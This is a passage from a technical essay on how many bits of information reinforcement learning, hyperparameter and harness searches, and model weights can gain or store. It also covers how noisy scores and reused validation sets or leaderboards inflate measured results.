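A right-or-wrong reward supplies less information per token as episodes get longer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that predicting text supplies at most about 16 bits per token at the start of training and about 3 for most of it. With a right-or-wrong reward, a reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's episode of a million tokens supplies less than 0.000001.

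To check the figure of 3 bits, the article divides GPT-4's estimated storage by its training tokens and gets the same number. This match depends on the assumption that each weight stores about 30 bits, but Thinking Machines cites research that puts capacity at about 2 bits per weight, which would leave room for only 0.2 bits per token. Even then, the estimated gap between the two kinds of training would remain in the thousands or more.

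Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* looks for the effect in performance data and estimates that training with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times as much computation to answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. The estimate also doesn't follow from the shortage of bits alone. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computation as text prediction at every level of performance, its performance curve, plotted against the logarithm of computation, would be shifted to the right but equally steep. The curve would be flatter only if the information gained per unit of computation fell as training went on, as it does when episodes become longer.

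### Fewer bits, better aimed

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, even though it provides far fewer bits than text prediction does. The usual explanation is that some bits are more useful than others. Predicting text requires a model to learn spelling, names, style and many incidental facts, most of which have nothing to do with solving a given problem, whereas a reward depends only on success. A few hundred bits about success may be more useful than millions about everything else, especially if the model already has most of the necessary skill.

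*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) explains the mechanism. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, only the features that help it succeed correlate with reward. Over many attempts, the useful signal accumulates and the rest cancels out. A worked solution has no reward to separate the two, so supervised training has to copy both the useful steps and the incidental wording.

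One experiment tested this by training so few numbers that the model had no room for incidental detail. A fixed random projection turned 13 trainable numbers, totalling 208 bits, into changes throughout a model with about 7.6 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

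Some of the first gain may come from formatting, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in another of Morris and colleagues' set-ups. Harder problems give more convincing evidence. Training 13 numbers (208 bits in total) raised the average across six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights, which raised it to 55.2%. The comparison with supervised training is less clear-cut because the worked solutions didn't come from the model itself. Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

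In other cases, the method that gets more bits of feedback does better. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,877 problems in diagnosing failed AI training runs. On the hard problems, supervised training on 1,200 worked answers raised the base model's score from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the same base model raised it only to 0.314. Fifteen steps is a short run, so this doesn't show what a longer one would have achieved.

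Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after the supervised training added 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. The likely reason is that the model kept making the same mistakes. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares several attempts at one problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If every attempt contains the same error, they all get the same reward and the update is zero.

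A model can improve even when its reward contains no information about the task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's answers to arithmetic problems by tossing a coin, and they prove that such rewards carry zero bits of information about which answers are correct. They used OLMo-2, a seven-billion-weight model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. One copy came from shortly after the start of a later training phase that used more carefully chosen data. It began at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. A copy from just before that phase gained 4.3 points from coin tosses but 79.5 from correct rewards.

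The effect is erratic. Among 12 copies from the later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10. Picking the best of the eight runs by accuracy would add an outer search, which could supply as many as 3 bits of real information, so the averages are the fairer measure.

In a further experiment, both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, so the difference between them came from the models rather than from chance in the rewards. With answers written by the weaker copy, the stronger copy reached as much as 80.0%, while the weaker copy never finished above 9.5%. These results show that training on their own attempts can help some models even when the rewards are random, contrary to the assumption by Morris and colleagues that without a reward, a model's attempts contain no useful signal for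 improving at the task.

The bit counts still limit what a policy-gradient update can reveal about the reward. They don't predict how much a model will improve, because that depends on what it can already do. Experiments like the one by Morris and colleagues show that a few bits can be enough when the base model is close to solving the task. They don't show that reward alone could have produced such a model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of when right-or-wrong rewards are enough and when a learner needs richer supervision.

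### One bit, applied to every weight

Reinforcement learning is closer to an outer search than to supervised training in how much information it gets from each trial. Neither reinforcement learning nor an outer search can favour a success until the model has produced one, but they use the result differently.

An outer loop keeps or discards a whole candidate, while policy gradient uses each reward to update every weight. In the running example, testing one harness produces 300 answers, which the loop reduces to one score and then to a decision to keep or discard the harness. If the model is right 60% of the time, reinforcement learning could get at most 291 bits from the same 300 answers, with each reward credited to its own answer. Repeated attempts at the same questions would tend to provide less and less information.

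Search and reinforcement learning can also share an update rule, in which each step is weighted by reward. *Iterative RandOpt* sorts methods by what they vary. Policy gradient tries different outputs from one model, while search in weight space tries slightly altered copies of the model. MeZO belongs with weight-space search because it perturbs weights, though it has the effect of gradient training. A harness search usually can't take a reward-weighted step, because there is no halfway point between two programs.

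### Outer loops that follow gradients

Some outer loops do compute gradients. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) treats a complete training run as one long calculation that turns hyperparameters into a validation loss. Backpropagating through the entire run gives the derivative of that loss with respect to every continuous hyperparameter.

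The main obstacle is memory. Backpropagating through training requires the weights from every step, and a large network may take tens of thousands of steps. Maclaurin and colleagues avoid storing all these weights by running training in reverse to reconstruct them. Their training method, gradient descent with momentum, keeps a running velocity for each weight and shrinks it at every step. Rounding then destroys a little information, which the computer must save to reverse the step exactly. When each step multiplies the velocity by 0.9, the lost information averages about 0.15 bits per number, and saving it takes about 200 times less memory than saving the weights.

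An ordinary search gets one validation loss from each training run, and in practice it works poorly with more than 10 to 20 hyperparameters. With gradients, the information from each run grows with the number of hyperparameters. Maclaurin and colleagues tuned 800 learning rates at once, one for each group of weights at each of 100 training steps, typically using about 50 training runs. In another experiment, they gave each of 7,840 weights its own penalty for growing large. They also started from ten blank images and adjusted every pixel until the images formed a useful training set for recognising handwritten digits.

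These were small networks, and the method has limits that don't depend on size. With a high learning rate, training becomes chaotic, and the derivative no longer predicts whether the loss will rise or fall over any useful change in the settings. Thousands of settings can also overfit the validation examples, just as weights can overfit the training examples. The method needs settings that vary continuously, so it can't directly choose the number of layers or rewrite a harness's code.

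An outer loop that adjusts settings by gradient can become identical to gradient training. The initial weights are also a setting, so the outer loop could adjust them by gradient too. Maclaurin and colleagues point out that if the learning rates inside the loop were then zero, the training data would have no effect and the outer loop would be doing ordinary gradient training on the validation set. They chose not to try this.

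## Degrees of freedom and evaluation budgets added up

Two quantities limit how much an outer loop can write into a system: how much its settings can hold, and how much its evaluations return. If the search can produce M distinguishable versions of the system, its final choice holds at most log₂ M bits. If the evaluations can turn out in F distinguishable ways, they supply at most log₂ F bits. The information that passes from the evaluations into the system therefore obeys

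information written ≤ min(log₂ M, log₂ F)

For example, the sweep of three learning rates in *Depth Memory* could add at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information to the training set-up, however long each training run was.

This limit applies only to information gained from evaluations, not to the proposer's prior knowledge. It also doesn't limit the size of the improvement, because a single bit is enough to choose between a harness that works and one that crashes.

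### What the settings can hold

Five hyperparameters with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations, so a choice of settings can hold log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. With a hundred values each, there would be ten billion combinations, but the capacity would only double to about 33 bits.

A prompt can hold far more. If each of its 500 tokens can be any of 100,000 words or pieces of words, the prompt holds 500 × 16.6, or about 8,300 bits, but nearly all such prompts are gibberish. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that text supplies about 3 bits per token for most of training, which suggests that 500 tokens of readable prose hold roughly 1,500 bits. A search that picks one of 50 prepared wordings can put less than 6 bits into the prompt.

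The capacity of a harness depends on which parts the search may change. *MESH-Harness* (Shang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into slots, such as retrieval or recovery from failures, and keeps ten versions of the code for each. Each slot adds 3.3 bits, so a harness with six slots would have a million combinations, or 20 bits. But a language model also rewrites some of the code during the search, so the true capacity is that of the code itself, which can run to thousands of bits.

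Weights are harder to assess, because the number of digits used to store a weight is a poor measure of how much it can usefully record. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters, the small add-ons that LoRA trains, by making them memorize noise. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no general knowledge could help predict. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 504. Tan and colleagues added up these savings across all sequences, repeated the measurement with more sequences, and took the highest total as the capacity.

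On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, a minimal adapter of 550,000 weights stored 2.53 bits per weight, or about 1.4 million bits. These are lower bounds, because the totals were still rising when training stopped. Tan and colleagues calculate that a 40-million-weight adapter on a seven-billion-weight model could hold about 80 million bits, though they tested no model larger than 1.5 billion weights. The nine-billion-weight model in the running example would hold about 36 billion bits if the figure of 3.95 bits per weight still applied to a model 4,000 times larger than the one measured.

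Two sets of weights of the same size can store different amounts of information. At about 37,000 weights, an adapter on the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per weight, and one on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03. Prompt tuning, which puts trained lists of numbers in front of the input in place of words, stored only 0.19 bits in each of its 36,000 numbers. Its total of about 6,900 bits is close to the maximum for a 500-token prompt in words.

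You can't tell from an adapter's capacity in bits whether it will produce skilled behaviour, because that depends largely on the model beneath it. Tan and colleagues also attached an adapter to a model with random weights, which could do nothing useful. When they let training adjust one extra number that scales the model's outputs, this adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than the 2.96 stored on a trained model with the same adjustment.

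### How many of the settings matter

A search may have many settings of which only a few affect the result. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that random search is more efficient than grid search in this case. Suppose that accuracy depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on a second hyperparameter. A three-by-three grid takes nine training runs but tests only three learning rates, each three times. Nine random settings test nine different learning rates, as many as if the second hyperparameter didn't exist.

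The effective dimension is the number of settings that noticeably affect the result. To estimate it, Bergstra and Bengio trained small networks with randomly drawn settings on eight image datasets and fitted a statistical model of how quickly accuracy changed with each of seven hyperparameters. Only one to four of the seven mattered on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the penalty on large weights mattered only on some datasets and the number of hidden units on others, so nobody could have designed a smaller grid in advance that suited them all. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

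Some of these searches needed only a few bits of selection. On plain handwritten digits, four or eight trials often did as well as much larger experiments. Bergstra and Bengio infer that the best region took up about a quarter or an eighth of the space, so finding it required only 2 or 3 bits. By comparison, specifying one combination of seven hyperparameters with ten values each takes about 23 bits.

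Adding settings can also make a search harder but improve its best result. When Bergstra and Bengio added choices about how to preprocess the images, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the grids consistently, because many kinds of preprocessing hurt performance. With 64 or more trials, however, it found better networks than it had in the smaller space.

The same gap between available and necessary settings appears in the weights. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed the results of reinforcement learning. They trained an ordinary adapter, trained a much smaller one to imitate it, and rounded the smaller adapter's numbers. The result was on average 14,796 times smaller than the original, and it kept between 84% and 97% of the performance across mathematics, programming, general knowledge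 and database queries.

Their reason for compressing so hard was to guarantee the model's accuracy on new problems. If the change to the model takes C bits to describe and training uses m problems, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on new problems falls short of the training accuracy by at most about

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

provided each problem gets many attempts. With 10,000 problems and 95% confidence, the description has to be shorter than about 270 bits to limit the shortfall to ten percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on how anyone found the change, so Zhu and colleagues could search with a large adapter and pay only for the small one. Searching with the large adapter also worked better. On mathematics, the small adapter earned about 10% more reward by imitating the large one than by learning directly from rewards. A search may therefore benefit from many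 more degrees of freedom than its result needs.

These descriptions are short because they specify only changes to a trained model. The same few hundred bits could not specify the model itself.

### What 80 evaluations can return

In the running example, 80 harnesses each answer the same 300 questions. The amount of information this supplies depends on how much of the resulting data the search passes on to the proposer.

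If someone writes all 80 harnesses before seeing any scores, the scores can affect only the final choice. That choice contains at most log₂ 80 (about 6.3) bits of information from the scores, however many questions are used to make it. Grid search, random search and selection among finished checkpoints all work this way.

Suppose instead that each new harness modifies the current best one, and that the only feedback is whether the change is accepted. The 80 yes-or-no decisions then supply at most 80 bits, and usually far fewer. If later proposals were no better than earlier ones, the tenth harness would have a 1 in 10 chance of beating the previous nine, the eightieth would have a 1 in 80 chance of beating the previous 79, and the 80 decisions would supply about 19 bits in total. A proposer that often improves on the current best would get more.

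Some methods use the scores themselves. At 8.2 bits each, 80 scores supply at most about 660 bits. Shang and colleagues use scores to fit a model that predicts a harness's performance from descriptions of its parts. Their search tests the combination of parts with the best mix of predicted performance and uncertainty. With this model, one score can change the ranking of many harnesses that the search has never run. But much of each score is due to chance. Under the earlier noise assumptions, the 80 scores supply only about 80 bits about how good the harnesses really are.

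A proposer that sees which questions each harness got right can receive up to 80 × 300, or 24,000 bits. It would receive that much only if the results were completely unpredictable, but similar harnesses tend to fail on the same questions. If each new harness matched its predecessor's results on 90% of the questions, the total would be at most about 11,400 bits.

Proposers that read complete execution records, as in *Meta-Harness*, receive even more information, because a record of failed queries and misread documents contains far more than a verdict. Counting the record's bits would mean little, since most of the text has no bearing on how to improve the harness. Shang and colleagues use scores to choose which combination to test next, and execution records to guide the language model that rewrites the parts. The limit of 660 bits would therefore apply to the choice of combinations but not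 to the rewriting.

Luo and colleagues tested how much feedback a search needs. On two of their benchmarks (one was HotpotQA), harnesses improved little when the search received no scores, but scores from a random subset of the questions helped almost as much as scores from all 300. Luo and colleagues then designed a method that tests an initial group of harnesses on every question and each later harness on only 60. It then runs extra tests on the leading candidates to pick a winner. This method used about half as many answers as full testing and achieved a higher average result in most settings. In the running example, that would mean 12,000 answers instead of 24,000. Much of the feedback from full testing must therefore be redundant for guiding the search.

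The extra tests at the end can't add to the 6.3 bits in the final choice, but they make it more likely that the chosen harness is a good one.

### Totals for reinforcement learning

A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most 1 bit per attempt, so the limit in bits for a whole training run equals the number of attempts. For Thinking Machines' mathematics training run, described earlier, the limit was 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which gives a limit of 5.3 million bits. If the model had succeeded 90% of the time throughout, the limit would have been about 2.5 million bits.

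The mathematics run's limit is only 13 times the 24,000 results in the running example, so a small harness search and a small reinforcement learning run can collect comparable amounts of feedback. The ratio grows to about 50,000 if the harness search uses its results only to pick one of 80 finished candidates.

In both reinforcement learning runs, the evaluations limit learning more than the weights do. Thinking Machines' smallest adapter has three million weights, which would hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per weight. Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Morris and colleagues succeeded by training only 13 numbers, so the change to the model can sometimes be even smaller.

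Tan and colleagues compared how much information supervised training and reinforcement learning store in the same adapter. They planted secrets among the training questions, such as a user's two-digit code, which the model could not work out from the question. Supervised training, which shows the model the answers, stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model had to guess a code before it could receive a reward for it. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the training data, the model guessed correctly between 0 and 10 times in 1,536 attempts. A training method can also store far less than its rewards allow. A perfect learner could remember a code after one correct guess, but for the code with 10 correct guesses, reinforcement learning reduced the number of bits needed to encode it by only 0.48.

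A model can also store information that the rewards didn't supply. On three-digit addition, supervised training and reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy, but supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The model could already solve most of these problems, so reinforcement learning often rewarded a right answer, which reinforced everything in that answer.

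The training questions also matter. Mao and colleagues trained a model with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The rewards were random in both versions, so the instruction must have made the difference.

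When a model learns to predict text, the weights become the tighter limit. At 3 bits per token, a trillion tokens would supply 3 trillion bits, about 80 times the estimated capacity of nine billion weights, so training has to discard or compress most of the text.

### How rare a trained network is

A different way to put a number on gradient training is to ask how often random weights would happen to give the same model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that the random process that sets the weights before training would produce a model that behaves like the trained one with a probability of

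1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

The second number is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Its base-2 logarithm is 360 million × 3.32, or about 1.2 billion bits. A model counts as behaving like the trained model if the average KL divergence between their predictions on a sample of text is less than 0.01 nats.

No experiment could measure such a probability by drawing random weights, so Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights. They move the weights in a random direction until the predictions differ by 0.01 nats, and record the distance r. In a space of n dimensions, a region that extends the same distance r in every direction has a volume proportional to rⁿ. Averaging rⁿ over many random directions therefore estimates the volume of an irregular region.

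Plain volume can be infinite, however, because some weights may have no effect on the test data, and the region extends infinitely far in their directions. Scherlis and Belrose solve this by weighting every point by how likely it was at the start of training, so the total is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The average is very hard to estimate because, with 31 million dimensions, extending the region 1% further in one direction multiplies that direction's contribution by a number with about 134,000 digits. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in rare directions that a sample of a thousand will almost certainly miss. The method also counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without leaving the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which uses a similar method, also notes that the largest distance found dominates the result and that the estimate is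 below the true volume.

To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more heavily in directions that probably have little effect on the model's behaviour, then correct for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from running averages that a common training method already keeps for each weight. This gave somewhat larger volume estimates for Pythia, which they consider more accurate. The probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so large errors are almost always underestimates. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how far their estimates are from the true volumes. Underestimating the volume overestimates the number of bits, so 1.2 billion bits is probably too high.

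The definition of similar behaviour makes little difference to the total. The measured volume grew roughly in proportion to the KL limit raised to the power n/2, so relaxing the limit tenfold, to 0.1 nats, would remove only about 51 million bits, or 4% of the total.

The choice of target is a more serious problem. The estimate covers only models that make nearly the same predictions as this particular Pythia. A training run from a different random start could produce an equally good model that lies outside this region because its predictions are somewhat different. A search for a good model can stop at any model this good, so the number of bits it needs depends on the share of the space taken up by all such models combined, which could be enormously larger than the share of this one region.

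*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studies a target of this broader kind in small image classifiers. One of its networks has 75,958 weights, each either +1 or −1, so specifying one exact set of weights takes 75,958 bits. Finding any network that correctly labels 300 training images, each from one of ten classes, would take only about 1,000 bits if random networks assigned labels at random. It may take fewer, because random networks tend to compute simple functions and real labels follow patterns.

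The method of Pakman and colleagues estimates only the relative numbers of networks at different levels of test accuracy, so it can't give the total share of networks that fit the training images. It can still predict what a search would find by guessing random weights until a network got every training image right.

With 300 handwritten digits as the training set, the typical network found this way would label 66.6% of new images correctly, compared with an average of 83.2% for networks trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed as the training set grew. In these experiments, even unlimited guesses selected on the training score alone would usually give a worse network than gradient training. Bits of selection on the training score don't measure that difference, because a perfect score on the training images is equally rare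 whichever method reaches it.

### The figures together

The table puts the limits and estimates side by side. The rows for 80 harnesses refer to the running example.

| What the figure describes | Bits | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity of the settings** | | |
| Five hyperparameters with ten values each | 17 | Upper bound |
| Prompt of 500 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 8,300 | Upper bound |
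| Minimal adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.4 million | Measured lower bound |
| Medium-sized adapter on a seven-billion-weight model | 80 million | Extrapolation from smaller models |
| All weights of a nine-billion-weight model | 36 billion | Extrapolation from a tiny model |
| **Information from evaluations or data** | | |
| Final choice among 80 harnesses | 6.3 | Upper bound |
| 80 decisions to accept or reject | 80 | Upper bound |
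| 80 scores out of 300 | 660 | Upper bound |
| 80 harnesses, every answer marked right or wrong | 24,000 | Upper bound |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 320,000 | Upper bound, at 1 bit per attempt |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | Upper bound, at 1 bit per attempt |
| Predicting a trillion tokens of text | 3 trillion | Rough estimate, at 3 bits per token |
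| **Rarity among random weights** | | |
| Behaviour of the trained Pythia 31M | 1.2 billion | Estimate, probably too high |

For any search, the smaller of the two limits applies. A search over 500-token prompts that learns only the scores of 80 candidates can write at most 660 bits, although the prompt can hold 8,300. If the proposer sees whether each answer was right or wrong, the evaluations could supply 24,000 bits, so the prompt's capacity becomes the limit. A search over five hyperparameters can't write more than 17 bits, whatever feedback it gets.

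The figure for Pythia is relevant to a search that tries to replace gradient training altogether. A harness search starts from a trained model and leaves its weights alone, so it would not have to reach that figure. A search that replaces training could not succeed by guessing complete sets of weights, but it could in principle accumulate selection over many rounds. Choosing the best of 80 candidates gives a KL divergence of at most 4.9 bits per round, so reaching 1.2 billion bits would take at least 240 million rounds and about 20 billion candidates. That assumes every round's progress lasts to the end, which is unlikely with random changes to millions of weights and noisy scores.

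## Noisy scores and repeated use of a validation set

Part of a winning harness's validation score comes from luck with the particular questions, so some of the measured selection is for luck rather than quality.

### How much of a winner's lead is real

Write a harness's score as s = t + e, where t is its true accuracy, the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of similar questions, and e is the error from using a limited sample. For n right-or-wrong questions, the error has a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)/n), which is at most 2.9 percentage points when n is 300. Let the candidates' true accuracies vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and let the errors have standard deviation ν. If both are normal and independent of each other, the best estimate of a harness's true accuracy is

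E[t | s] = μ + [τ² / (τ² + ν²)] × (s − μ)

The numerator is the covariance between true accuracy and score, and the denominator is the variance of the scores. Since the search picks its winner using only the scores, the formula applies to the winner too. The fraction is the share of the winner's lead over the average score that reflects higher true accuracy.

If the true spread is 3 points and scores are based on 300 questions, this share is 9/(9 + 8.3), or about half. In the running example, the best harness scores 0.72. If the 80 candidates average 0.60, about 6 points of the winner's 12-point lead over the average are real, and it should score about 0.66 on new questions. Three quarters of the lead would be real if the true spread were 5 points, but only 11% if it were 1 point. A search that only rewords a prompt may produce candidates so similar that the winner's lead is mostly luck.

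Noise also reduces the bits of selection for true accuracy. The best-scoring of 80 harnesses averages 2.43 standard deviations above the mean in score, but only 2.43 × √0.52, or 1.75, in true accuracy. With perfect measurement, the best of about 16 harnesses would do as well. The search therefore achieves 6.3 bits of selection on the score but only about 4 on true accuracy.

### How far luck can inflate the best score

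Even if all the candidates are equally good, one of them will score highest. When k candidates are fixed before anyone scores them on n questions, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by an average of at most

√(ln k / 2n)

To derive this, note that the average of n right-or-wrong answers strays from its expected value no more than a normal variable with variance 1/(4n) would. For any positive number λ, the largest of the k errors is then on average at most

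(ln k)/λ + λ/(8n)

Setting λ to √(8n ln k) minimizes this and gives the bound. The bound has the same form as Mroueh's limit on the gain from selection, with measurement error in place of quality.

For 80 candidates and 300 questions, the bound is 8.5 points. If the errors are normal and independent, the actual average is about 7.0 points. The bound depends more on the number of questions than on the number of candidates. Increasing the candidates to a million raises it only to 15.2 points, whereas cutting the questions to 60 raises it to 19.1.

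Harnesses from the same search usually do better than this because they resemble one another. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, all their scores fall together, and the ranking hardly changes. Luo and colleagues give the variance of the difference between two harnesses' scores on the same n questions as

(σₐ² + σ_b² − 2σₐ_b) / n

where σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances of their results on single questions and σₐ_b is the covariance between those results. The more often the harnesses succeed and fail on the same questions, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise in the comparison. Take two harnesses that are each right about half the time and get the same result on 90% of questions. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 4.1 if they answered separate sets of questions. If all 80 candidates were this similar, the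 average inflation would fall from 7.0 points to 3.1. With a true spread of 3 points, the real share of the winner's lead would rise from about half to 84%.

Luo and colleagues tested whether giving harnesses the same questions helps to rank them, by replaying 24 complete searches as if most harnesses had answered only 60 of the 300 questions. Among pairs of harnesses whose full scores differed by at most 3 points, the 60 answers put 63% in the right order when each harness had its own random questions, and 65% when every harness had the same random questions. This rose to 73% when the shared questions were ones on which earlier harnesses had disagreed.

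### When scores shape the next candidates

The bound of 8.5 points no longer holds if earlier scores influence later candidates, as they do in most harness searches. A new candidate can then combine features that each raised an earlier candidate's score by chance.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much repeated use can inflate a score. A competition hides a list of yes-or-no labels and tells entrants how many they guessed correctly. An attacker submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each list kept matches slightly more than half the hidden labels by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 300 labels and 80 random lists, the best single list would average about 57%, and the vote would score about 61%. With 1,000 lists, the figures would be 59% and 85%. On new labels, all of these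 entries would average 50%. With k lists and n labels, the inflation from this attack initially grows in proportion to √(k/n), much faster than the √(ln k / n) from picking the best single list.

Reusing a validation set can also inflate the scores of someone who isn't trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which serve as a validation set. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst would have needed to choose the best of more than 10¹⁴⁶ classifiers fixed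 in advance to get the same 13 points of inflation.

The number of bits the feedback reveals limits this kind of overfitting. If all the feedback so far fits into b bits, the search can continue in at most 2ᵇ different ways. Suppose each possible continuation, if fixed in advance, would have a probability of at most β of producing a misleading score. Dwork and colleagues prove that the continuation the search actually takes then has a probability of at most 2ᵇβ of producing one. For example, 10 bits of feedback can raise a one-in-a-million risk to about one in a thousand.

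*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a result by Russo and Zou that gives a similar limit on the average inflation. For right-or-wrong questions, the limit is √(I/2n), where I is the information, in nats, that the final choice contains about the validation answers. A choice among k fixed candidates contains at most ln k nats, which gives the earlier bound. On 300 questions, the limit is about 15 points for the 19 bits estimated earlier for 80 decisions to accept or reject a harness. For all 80 scores, which contain up to 660 bits, it is 87 points, which is too high to be useful. A search's inflation may be far below these limits, but only a low limit guarantees that its score is roughly right.

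Two methods protect a validation set by revealing less about it. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, compares a classifier's average score on the training and holdout sets. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, revealing only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

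Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 0.05, the reported score, which lies between 0 and 1, can improve only about 20 times, so even a long series of submissions reveals little information about the hidden labels. In a test with 4,000 hidden labels, the random-guess attack badly distorted the scores on an ordinary leaderboard, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance.

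Ordinary competitions can also avoid serious overfitting without such protection. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest to predict photo quality, where entrants saw scores on 3,600 examples and the organisers kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. The differences between the two sets of scores were small enough to be due to chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a holdout set only to check for clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

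### Image benchmarks after a decade of reuse

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of this. Researchers had been comparing models on two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original steps for collecting and labelling images to make new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

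The pattern across models suggests that something other than overfitting caused these drops. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy on the new ones, but they lost less than earlier models. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older design fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed.

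Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They asked paid workers which images showed a given object, and built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how many workers had to agree. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the set with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most. They can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, because such overfitting would leave the differences between models unchanged.

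The size of the test sets may explain much of the result. ImageNet's original validation set has 50,000 images, so even the best of a million models fixed in advance would gain at most 1.2 points from luck. Recht and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have used the test sets much as the Ladder does, and that the models may have been too similar for their scores to differ much by luck. Many of the CIFAR-10 models made the same errors, but Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

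### Publishing the best of many variants

Overfitting is harder to avoid on a public leaderboard if developers can choose to publish only their best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they used those models to measure the effect of this selection.

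Two identical copies of one model, entered separately, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models isn't surprising. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but the margins of error overlap, so the two scores alone can't show how much. Choosing the higher-scoring version is still sensible, but it is a mistake to publish its winning score as if it came from a single test. A fresh round of votes would give a fair figure.

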